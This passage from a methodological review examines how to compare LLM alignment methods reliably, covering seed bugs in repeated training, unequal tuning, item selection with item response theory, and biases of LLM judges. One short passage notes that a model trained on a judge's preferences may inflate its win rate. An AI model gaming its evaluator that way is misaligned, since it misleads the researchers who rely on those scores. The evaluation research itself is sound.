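Li also found a bug that anyone repeating training runs should check for. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses a seed of 0 unless the program sets another. Li's program didn't set one, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. Three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%, which could be mistaken for perfect stability.

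After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, so the original order of examples had been a lucky one, worth about 2 points. (Li gives the standard deviation of these three scores as 0.61, dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one fewer and gives 0.75.)

The bug also makes the hundred-run comparison harder to interpret. Twelve of the twenty methods each ended all five runs with exactly the same loss, as the bug would cause. If those runs produced identical models, their answers should also have been identical, because the models always chose their most probable next word. But every method's accuracy varied between runs, so it is unclear what the standard deviations of those twelve methods measure.

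In the repaired runs, IPO's worst score (52.01%) was higher than DPO's best. IPO led by 3.2 points on average, with a p-value of about 0.01 before any correction. Li reads the results as confirming that the loss function matters little, but they fit a modest real advantage for IPO at least as well.

### Rankings that change with model size

A separate part of Li's study compared eight algorithms on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, a form of GRPO came first with 58.0%, and SimPO trailed DPO by 10 points. At 7 billion, where Li did not run GRPO, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. If rankings reverse like this, repeated runs on a small model are little help in choosing a method for a large one.

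The reversal is less clear than it looks. The runs at 7 billion parameters predate the bug fix, so each method effectively had one run, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is half the floor for an s of 1 point. The scoring rule matters even more, because those figures count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a looser rule, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO falls to fourth of five with 81.0%, so SimPO's rise to the top was largely due to formatting. SimPO still gained on DPO between the two sizes under either rule, which suggests that a method's effect depends on scale.

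All these results concern mathematics, but the variants' inventors mostly claim that their methods produce responses people prefer, and a method could do that without raising a model's GSM8K score. The differences may not even extend to other mathematics problems. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, five methods whose GSM8K scores spanned 19 points scored within 0.54 points of one another, which is less than the standard error of a single score.

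### Three seeds on AlpacaEval 2

Evidence from preference benchmarks is scarcer. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, propose GAPO, which resembles SimPO but gives less weight to preference pairs whose signal is fragile. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with each method on three new seeds and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They separately reported results for the seed they had used during development.

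| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | SD | Development seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 | 1.37 | 32.10 |
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 | 0.72 | 35.70 |

GAPO's worst run beat SimPO's best. Welch's test on the 3.07-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.04, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.9 points. A paired test, which subtracts the scores seed by seed, lowers the p-value to about 0.016. Pairing helps if a seed affects both methods' scores similarly, for instance through the order of examples, but it halves the degrees of freedom. Researchers should choose between the two tests before seeing the scores.

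GAPO's development seed scored higher than all three new seeds, by 1.2 points on average. This is expected when researchers make their choices while watching one seed, and it is a good reason to report fresh seeds. But Cho and colleagues also compared different settings for GAPO on AlpacaEval 2, and the settings in their main results scored best there. The three new runs used the same settings and the same 805 prompts, so they keep any advantage that came from choosing those settings.

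A standard deviation of about 1 point across seeds also overstates the floor somewhat. Each new model writes new responses, and with 805 prompts, chance differences between those responses could by themselves produce a spread of about 1 point. More prompts would average that part out. Given enough runs, splitting the prompts in half at random can separate this noise from the effect of the seed. If runs that do well on one half also tend to do well on the other, the seed is shifting the whole score, and only more runs will average that shift out.

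### Runs that fail

The formulas assume that results from repeated runs follow a bell curve, but some training methods work well most of the time and occasionally fail. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been interpreting.

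They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. They also noticed that the scores looked more like one run in three failing than like ordinary scatter. If a method fails in a third of its runs, a set of three runs will include no failures about 30% of the time.

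Reinforcement learning and online training can fail more severely. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the response pairs. With OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges, win rates had standard deviations of 0.1 to 5.2 points over three seeds. With a weak reward model as the judge, one configuration had an average win rate of 74% with a standard deviation of 39 points, because training sometimes collapsed. For such results, it is more useful to report how many runs failed and how well the others did than to report an average.

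### Late checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Researchers who can train a model only once may still have several checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the variation in benchmark scores across these late checkpoints was highly correlated with the variation between random seeds. They used the checkpoint variation as their standard measure of noise because it requires no extra training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they used the last 30 checkpoints.

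The correlation makes checkpoints useful for choosing benchmarks, since a benchmark whose scores fluctuate late in training will probably vary between seeds too. But an error bar would need the two standard deviations to be equal, and the correlation doesn't show that they are. The evidence also comes from pretraining, and alignment runs are much shorter. Many of them lower the learning rate almost to zero at the end, so their last few checkpoints may be nearly the same model and would then understate the variation between seeds. Checkpoints from a successful run also can't show how often other runs fail. Training one method with several seeds and comparing their spread with that of its checkpoints would show how far checkpoints can be trusted as a substitute for seeds.

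### Unequal tuning

Training with more seeds does not correct for one method having better settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models with DPO under many combinations of learning rate and β. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was 176 Elo points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings left the model worse than before training.

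Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or training datasets, and they also depended on the goal. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that gave the best results on tests such as GSM8K was five times the one that gave the best chat responses. Copying a competing method's settings from its original paper can therefore put that method at a large disadvantage.

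In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tuned only their own method, RePO, for the mathematics experiments, and it ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. RePO beat DPO by 3.2 points on GSM8K with the smaller of two models, but there is no way to tell how much of that came from the method. Their supplementary results over "five random seeds" do not help, because those seeds control how a finished model samples its answers and so measure prediction noise rather than variation between training runs.

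Tuning may also partly explain the one significant result in the hundred-run comparison, SimPO's 11.5-point deficit. Li used default settings for each variant and lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values of 2.0 and 2.5 for the same method, at least twenty times as high.

Searching gives a method an advantage even when all the settings are equally good. If run-to-run variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 16 equally good settings will score 1.8 points above average by luck, so a new method with 16 tries would beat an equally good rival with one try by 1.8 points on average. *Pre-DPO* avoids most of this advantage by searching in two stages for both DPO and SimPO. The searches amount to about 15 tries for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which would leave a difference in luck of only about 0.1 points.

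Researchers can remove this luck by choosing the settings on separate prompts, then retraining each method at its chosen settings with new seeds and reporting only those runs. The search can save compute by stopping runs early, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20% to 30% of training. Loss on held-out preference data was a poor guide to choosing settings, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results.

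### Is repeated training affordable?

The usual objection to this view, cost, is weak for small models, which many papers on alignment methods use. Li's hundred runs took about 30 hours of GPU time, and the whole study took about 235 hours, which cost roughly $700. Far larger searches are common. Spangher and colleagues used 3,500 runs to find good settings for their ranking, and a small fraction of that number would have been enough to repeat the best ones.

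A few runs can be enough when training is stable. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model five times with each of two reinforcement learning methods. The methods averaged 42.8% and 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.0015. The same gap would have been well short of significance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which was typical of Li's methods.

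Repeats are possible on larger models too. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on three seeds, and its baseline method had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Larger models may also need fewer repeats. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve coding, and its standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and under 0.5 at 32 billion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the floor for one run per method falls to 2 points. But this is one task, and in Li's repaired runs DPO varied more at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

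The objection is strongest for the largest models, where even a second run may be impossible. Even so, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for measurements such as training speed, but not as evidence of a 2-point gain in accuracy.

Researchers can also learn more from a limited number of runs by spreading them over different base models instead of repeating one. Cho and colleagues compared GAPO and SimPO on four base models, with one main run each, and GAPO led by 3.6, 3.0, 2.7 and 1.6 points. If the spread of the Mistral seeds is a fair guide, a lead between single runs must be about 4.3 points to be convincing, so none of these would be convincing alone. Tested together as four paired differences, they give a p-value of about 0.007. The shared prompts and GAPO's extra tuning still weaken the result, but luck in training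 is no longer a likely explanation. Four runs on one base model would have estimated the gap for that model more precisely, but would not have shown whether it holds for any other.

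## Does selecting items work for closely related models?

On the second view, researchers can get the same power from fewer items if they know each item's difficulty and discrimination. Estimating these requires results from many models, ranging from weak to strong. But alignment methods produce models that share a base and most of their behaviour. Supporters of the first view can object that items chosen to separate weak models from strong ones may not separate such similar models, and that a larger random sample is safer.

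### How many models it takes to calibrate an item

An item's discrimination is the steepness of a curve, so researchers can only measure it by comparing models at different points along that curve. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and N models answer it once each. If the models' abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution, the estimated discrimination has a standard error of about 2.6/√N, which is 0.76 with 12 models, 0.26 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. With 12 models, researchers usually could not tell this item from one with no discrimination.

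Closely related models are nearly useless for calibrating items. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, it takes about 5,800 of them to match the precision of 100 varied models. Researchers therefore have to calibrate on varied models and hope that the results carry over to closely related ones.

More items or repeated answers are a poor substitute for more models. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the estimates of model ability but did little for the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a new test-taker.

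They also warn that related models may not count as independent, and public leaderboards are full of fine-tuned copies. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 leaderboard models from only 50 combinations of base family and size, and treats this redundancy as harmless for estimating items. But if models from one base tend to pass and fail the same items, the effective number of models could be closer to 50 than to 1,000, and the standard error in the example closer to 0.37 than to 0.08.

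In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions. They generated artificial results under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. Two of the tools, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are long established. The other two are variational inference, a faster approximation, and a neural network of the type Zhou and colleagues used.

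Developers designed the standard tools for human exams, which have many test-takers and relatively few items. AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items, and the models' abilities often form clusters instead of a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues found that classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The scalable tools did run, but they could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve, so a completed calculation is not evidence that the item parameters are right.

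### Picking the luckiest items

Errors in estimated discrimination matter more when researchers select the items with the highest estimates, because some of those estimates are high by luck. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this effect with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated the discrimination of those items in the other. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination, respectively.

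Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised those figures to 68% and 76%. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so even these items would carry only about half the information their first estimates implied. A test based on those estimates would need about twice as many items as planned. Researchers can avoid this shortfall by selecting items with one group of models and calculating power from another.

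When there are few calibration models, it may be better not to estimate discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and a standard test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. Yet equal discrimination scored better on seven of them under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared how well IRT models predicted results left out of the fitting, and the version with equal discriminations did best in three of four categories. Choosing items by difficulty alone loses some potential precision, but it relies on fewer uncertain estimates.

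*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to Zhou and colleagues' neural network, using 12 models and 29,309 of their items. With the original single-value estimates, 21% to 88% of items appeared to carry almost no information, depending on the ability chosen as the reference point. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced this to 0% to 9%. Many items had looked useless only because the calculation treated their uncertain difficulty estimates as exact.

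Neither version was a reliable way to choose items. Mandujano Reyes checked how well subsets reproduced the ability ranking from the full set. Ranking the models by accuracy on 1,000 items gave a Kendall's τ of 0.69 for items chosen on the original information estimates, 0.87 for the averaged version and about 0.89 for random items. Zhou and colleagues compared their rankings with human votes, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. A random sample naturally reproduces the full set well, including any faults in it.

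Mandujano Reyes also reports confidently separating only 2 of the 66 pairs of models by ability. That figure probably understates what the data can show. If two models disagree on 30% of 29,309 items, a paired comparison has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.9 points, and these models ranged from small, older ones to much stronger ones. The wide intervals probably come from the approximation. Mandujano Reyes validated it by checking predictions of individual answers, which is a weak test of whether the intervals for ability have the right width.

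### Chosen items against random ones

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used several hundred leaderboard models to test whether chosen items beat random ones on models that played no part in the choice. They chose small subsets of a benchmark using some of the models, then checked whether each subset put pairs of other models in the same order as the full benchmark did.

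For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten items ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time. Subsets often needed about 250 items to order fairly similar models consistently, and at that size random sampling was competitive. Among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of comparisons were unlikely to be preserved with only 25 items.

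Yauney and colleagues count a subset of items as reliable if it ranks two models correctly 80% of the time. That requires a true gap between the models of only 0.84 standard errors. Getting a significant result with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, more than three times as large.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern on safety benchmarks. They built three 25-item tests and used them to estimate the scores of held-out models.

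| Ability | Error, 25 chosen items | Error, 25 random items | Random items needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | about 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | about 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | about 27 |

The last column assumes that error falls with the square root of the number of items. Selecting items saved at most about 20 items per test. Adaptive testing did better than random sampling on very short tests, but at 50 items random sampling estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Comparisons of alignment methods usually need hundreds or thousands of items, well beyond the range where selection helped here.

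The results also depend on how closely the calibration models resemble the models under test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chose items using weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30% of models. All but one of the selection methods, including IRT, did worse than a simple average over random items. Alignment researchers can reduce this risk by calibrating on models about as capable as their own, but those models may still behave differently.

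The diagnosis of an item can depend heavily on the reference models. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) flagged items on which success did not rise with a model's overall performance as expected. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of items when the reference models were six sizes of Qwen2.5, and 28.1% when the models came from several families.

These experiments don't rule out the second view. Most of them test whether a subset reproduces the full benchmark's scores or ranking, a task that suits random samples but differs from separating two sibling models. Some methods that work well for the first goal address an error that doesn't affect the second. For instance, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) draws several random subsets and uses a few cheap models to pick the most representative one. This is meant to reduce a shift in scores that all the tested models share, but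 a paired comparison already cancels any such shift.

### Spreading verdicts over types of prompt

Researchers can also select by type of prompt, for example by collecting a larger share of their verdicts on coding questions if those seem to separate two models best. Lee shows that this cannot help much when nobody knows which types of prompt the models differ on.

Suppose that type i makes up a share wᵢ of all prompts and has a preference margin of δᵢ. Lee defines the total signal μ as the average of δᵢ², weighted by those shares. Researchers have B verdicts and give Nᵢ of them to type i. Whatever plan and test they use, the chance of a false positive plus the chance of a missed difference can be as high as

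½ × exp(−C × μ × the smallest Nᵢ/wᵢ)

where C is a constant. The worst case arises when the whole difference lies in the type that received the fewest verdicts for its share. Proportional sampling gives every type the same ratio, B, so it leaves no weak spot. Any other plan gives at least one type a lower ratio.

The theorem assumes independent verdicts and margins of at most 25 points. It holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't rule out a saving of, say, a third. Lee presents it as a result about diffuse signal, where every type is about equally informative, but strictly it covers the worst case for researchers who don't know where the signal is. If the signal really is diffuse, selecting items doesn't help, for the simpler reason that moving verdicts between equally informative types changes nothing.

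Lee proves that a two-stage plan can do better when the models differ mainly on a few types. Researchers first collect a few verdicts on every type, then collect the rest on the types with the largest estimated margins. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and B wins 65% of comparisons on two of them and 50% on the others. The overall margin is 3 points, which takes about 2,180 verdicts to detect. On those two types alone, 87 verdicts would be enough.

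Finding those two types is the difficult part. Lee's rule suggests at least 23 screening verdicts per type in this example, or 230 in total. With 23 verdicts, each estimated margin has a standard error of 10 points, so types with no real difference will often look promising. Lee's simulations show that screening can still help without finding exactly the right types, as long as the types it keeps contain more than a proportional share of the signal.

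Noise can also make signal look concentrated when it isn't. Lee's check tests whether the top types hold at least 1.5 or 2 times their share of the estimated squared margins. If ten types all had a true margin of zero, the top two would hold more than half of the total on average, because squaring makes every chance deviation look like signal. Researchers should subtract the expected noise before applying the check.

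Lee replayed both plans on existing human votes. On Arena, two-stage sampling did not improve average power and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%, though most pairs showed no gain. Both averages are barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

A two-stage test also can't show that one model is better overall. It can show that two models differ on coding prompts, but the model that does better on those could do worse on everything else. That may be acceptable for an alignment method that targets one behaviour, but researchers can then choose the relevant prompts in advance and skip the screening.

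Of the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had a margin of 10 points or less. The median margin of those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90% power. Closely related models should have margins this small more often than the varied models on Arena do.

Lee suggests that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, because the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times lower on MT-Bench than on Arena for the same pairs of models. But MT-Bench would have lower variance even with similar prompts, because it has several votes per question, and averaging them reduces the effect of disagreement between voters. Arena almost never shows the same prompt twice to the same pair of models, so each prompt has one vote, and the variance between prompts includes all of that disagreement. Margins were not clearly larger on MT-Bench either.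 Among the well-sampled pairs in each dataset, the median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena.

### Siblings that differ in kind

So far, we have treated ability as a single number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation in models' scores across the eight benchmarks. They consider at least two abilities well established and the third less certain. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

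This matters for selection because an item can be sensitive to one ability and not to another. With two abilities, the IRT formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + k)))

where k sets how easy the item is. If two siblings differ by Δ₁ on the first ability and Δ₂ on the second, the expected gap between them on the item is about P(1 − P) × (a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂).

Suppose the calibration models differ mainly in θ₁. A fit with a single ability will then mostly measure a₁, so an item with an a₁ of 2 and an a₂ of 0 will look excellent, and one with an a₁ of 0.3 and an a₂ of 1.5 will look poor. But if a new alignment method changes only θ₂, only the second item can detect the change. More precise estimates of discrimination would not help, because they would still measure sensitivity to the wrong ability.

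Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for pairs of models that short tests cannot tell apart. Among 8,911 pairs, a 40-item test separated all but 41 on at least one benchmark. Of those 41, 24 paired different versions or sizes of a model from the same company, the closest the data comes to sibling models. Yet the two models in each of the 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the full set.

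The pairs are matched only as closely as 40 items can measure. Even if the items have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulty exactly matches the models' ability, a 40-item test has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.25 units of ability, so some of these pairs may also differ in ability. With all the items pooled, a gap of 1.8 points would be enough to separate a pair that disagrees on a fifth of them. But if each model does better on half of the items they disagree on, their average scores are the same, and adding more items of the same kind won't separate them.

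Some of the disagreement is also noise. When the researchers collected answers from the same model twice, the results differed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, and 25% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is high partly because the scoring rule applies a cut-off to a similarity score, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a failure.

This supports an objection from the third view, that researchers should measure how much answers vary before they blame the items. The objection follows from Wang's separation of prediction noise from data noise. Random changes in answers flatten an item's response curve, just as a judge's random errors do. If 25% of results change on repetition, the item loses about half its information at the centre of the curve. An item may therefore look weak because its scoring is unstable, and averaging several answers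 could recover much of its value.

Repeated answers can also show whether two siblings differ. If they disagree with each other much more often than each disagrees with itself across repeats, the difference is real. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this comparison to check whether online services were running the models they claimed to run. Two listed models disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items and with themselves on 10.0% to 10.2%, so they were probably the same model under two names.

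Such a test shows that two models differ, but not which is better. To judge that, researchers need to score each ability separately. A method that makes a model refuse more requests will tend to raise its HarmBench score and lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging the two scores could hide a large change. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the change easier to detect in the average, but the average then favors stricter models, and a model that refused everything would score highest.

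Separate scores require more items. With three abilities and a Bonferroni correction, each test needs about 1.33 times as many items as a single test would, and each ability needs its own items. Testing all three therefore takes about four times as many items as testing one.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the dispute. Researchers would calibrate items on models from other families, then train several models from one base with different alignment methods. For each pair of these models, they would compare the statistical power of a selected set of items with that of a random set of the same size. They would use a separate, much larger set of items to establish which differences are real, and train with several seeds per method to check whether those differences come from the method or from variation between training runs.

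Yauney and colleagues came closest to testing this. They tested their chosen items on held-out pairs of models, but their most similar models were the same size and had different base models. Hu and colleagues worked within one model family, and the items they chose scored an average of 17.9% higher on a measure of discrimination than those from the best rival method on each benchmark. However, they chose and tested the items on the same six Qwen3 models, which differed in size (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) rather than training method.

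The experiment would be practical for mathematics. Repeating Li's hundred low-compute training runs without the seed bug would produce the closely related models, and the item parameters could be estimated from the GSM8K results that public leaderboards already have for hundreds of other models. If 300 selected items then had as much statistical power as 1,000 random ones, that would support the second view. Preference benchmarks would need a separate experiment.

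Until someone runs it, researchers can get part of the benefit without IRT. On benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, they can sample eight answers to each item from the starting model that all the methods share, drop the items it always passes or always fails, and draw at random from the rest. This matches difficulty to the siblings without relying on discriminations estimated from unrelated models. It will discard some useful items, since a model that passes an item 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing it eight times in a row. The results will also apply only to items of middling difficulty for the starting model. If the starting model is itself part of the comparison, researchers need to score it on fresh answers, because the answers used for selection would bias its score.

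## When a precise result measures the judge's bias

Selecting items, using larger benchmarks, sampling repeated answers and adding training runs all reduce random error but not judge bias, so with more data the estimate converges on the wrong value.

Suppose method B only lengthens answers, and people like its answers exactly as much as method A's. B's true win rate is 50%, but the judge is biased toward longer answers and gives it 55%.

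| Prompts | Typical 95% interval for B's win rate | Chance of declaring B better |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.1% to 61.9% | 29% |
| 805 | 51.5% to 58.5% | 81% |
| 5,000 | 53.6% to 56.4% | over 99.9% |

When the judge is biased, a larger benchmark can be more likely to produce a false finding. If B also made answers slightly worse, so that its true win rate was 47.5%, the same preference for length would raise its measured win rate to 52.5%. With 5,000 prompts, researchers would declare the worse method better 94% of the time.

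The standard error of a head-to-head win rate falls below a judge bias of size b after about 0.25/b² prompts, which is 100 prompts for a bias of 5 points and 2,500 for a bias of 1 point. Beyond that, most of the remaining error comes from the judge's bias.

### What judges favour

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured how strongly fifteen judges favoured elaborate answers and answers shown first. They assembled answers from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each one, and added empty elaboration to some regardless of quality. They then extended the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

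θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first answer.

| Judge | Preference for elaboration (c) | Preference for first answer (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | +0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | +0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +1.36 |
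| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | +0.05 |

Correcting for elaboration helped the cheap, biased judges and made no difference to the strongest ones, which already picked out the five best answers of thirty. But those five were a clear step better than the rest, while two DPO variants may be almost level. Taken at face value, GPT-5.1's small coefficient would turn an even match into a 53.5% win rate. (The figures for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 come from only three sets of answers and one, respectively.)

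Word count is an imperfect proxy for what judges reward. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. However, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found a bias towards innocuous padding in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, at a rate of 55% for Qwen3-1.7B, their smallest judge, and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

A judge with almost no length bias can still respond to style. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and other citation-like decoration to answers without changing their substance. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Added length did not explain the effect.

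Even strong judges show position bias. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, the MiniMax judges changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts, compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found a similar decline in susceptibility, from 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to between 8% and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to establish, because that family's answers may really be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had too little data to determine whether its judges had this bias. In a comparison of alignment methods, both models usually share a base model, so any bias towards that base largely cancels out. The greater risk is that one method trains on preferences from the judge or a closely related model. The trained model may then learn the judge's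 preferences, which would raise its win rate whether or not people prefer its answers.

### What the corrections assume and cost

*Metric Match* (2026) describes AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate as a regression-based correction. The regression estimates how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Arena's style control adds terms for formatting, such as headings and lists.

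Comparisons alone cannot show how much to subtract. If we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer in the formula above and subtract the same amount from c, every predicted probability stays the same, so no number of verdicts can distinguish the two versions. Xu, Zeng and colleagues therefore gained no information about c when they increased the number of real verdicts 26-fold. Their software still returned an estimate because it also assumed that quality is unrelated to elaboration.

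Every model writes both long and short answers, so AlpacaEval's regression can estimate the length effect from that variation, but only if a model's longer answers are not also its better ones.

The assumption holds in some settings and fails in others. On part of LLMBar, a test whose worse answers are superficially attractive, a correction for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. That correction was trained on human labels, so it did not rely on the assumption. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, people tended to prefer longer summaries. After a correction for length, the ranking recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

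Length control also reduces precision. If B's answers are longer than A's by m words on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of s across prompts, the number of prompts needed grows by a factor of about 1 + m²/s². When m equals s, detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,570 verdicts instead of 785. If B's answers were longer by the same amount on every prompt, the regression could not separate length from quality.

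To measure the length effect directly, researchers can ask the judge to compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Quality cancels, leaving only c and κ. This design needs extra verdicts and assumes that rewriting changes nothing people value. Alternatively, researchers can use a few trusted labels to check whether a correction brings the judge's verdicts closer to people's. With ten or more labels, Xu, Zeng and colleagues never wrongly switched the correction on in 60 sets of answers, though the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, they switched it on in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

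Telling the judge to ignore style requires no extra judge calls, but it can hide real differences. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, strict instructions cut GPT-5.5's choices of the worse but decorated answer from 50.5% to zero. Such instructions also produced ties on pairs where one answer had a more complete chain of evidence, even though both human annotators had preferred that answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Suppose B is clearly better than A on 100 of 1,000 prompts and level on the rest, so its win rate is 55%. If the judge calls those 100 prompts ties, the expected margin is zero, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't reveal B's advantage. Zhao and colleagues restored at least 96.5% of correct choices by stripping the decoration in a separate step before judging, which doubled the number of calls to the judge.

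Swapping the order of the answers works better, because researchers control position. This method assumes that the judge favours a position equally whichever model's answer is there. The bias then cancels in the average, but position still decides some of the verdicts. With a κ of 1.36, Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equal answers about 80% of the time. A true win rate of 55% would fall to about 53.3% after averaging, and detecting it would take about 1,210 verdicts instead of 785. These could be two verdicts on each of 605 prompts or one on each of 1,210, provided that researchers calculate the win rate within each order before averaging. Swapping does not remove other biases. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, it did not improve the ranking, because the judges still favoured elaboration.

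### When the judge changes

Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and four MiniMax models as judges on four datasets, including LLMBar and a sample of human votes from Arena. They added two judges from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference. No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar (90%), MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, a broad set of paired responses (86%), and mimo-v2-pro on Arena (74%).

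Larger judges were not always more accurate either. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68% but left it almost unchanged on PandaLM. Of 18 upgrades from one model to the next in its family, only two produced a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. If a method's win rate changes when the judge does, that change is therefore weak evidence about the method. Researchers should score every method with the same judge and repeat the whole comparison if they replace it.

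A panel's bias is roughly the average of its members' biases, so panels of judges help when their members err differently. By the coefficients above, a panel of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have an average preference for elaboration of +0.21, but replacing Haiku with Llama would raise it to +0.97. Yang and colleagues found that even panels of different models gained less than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

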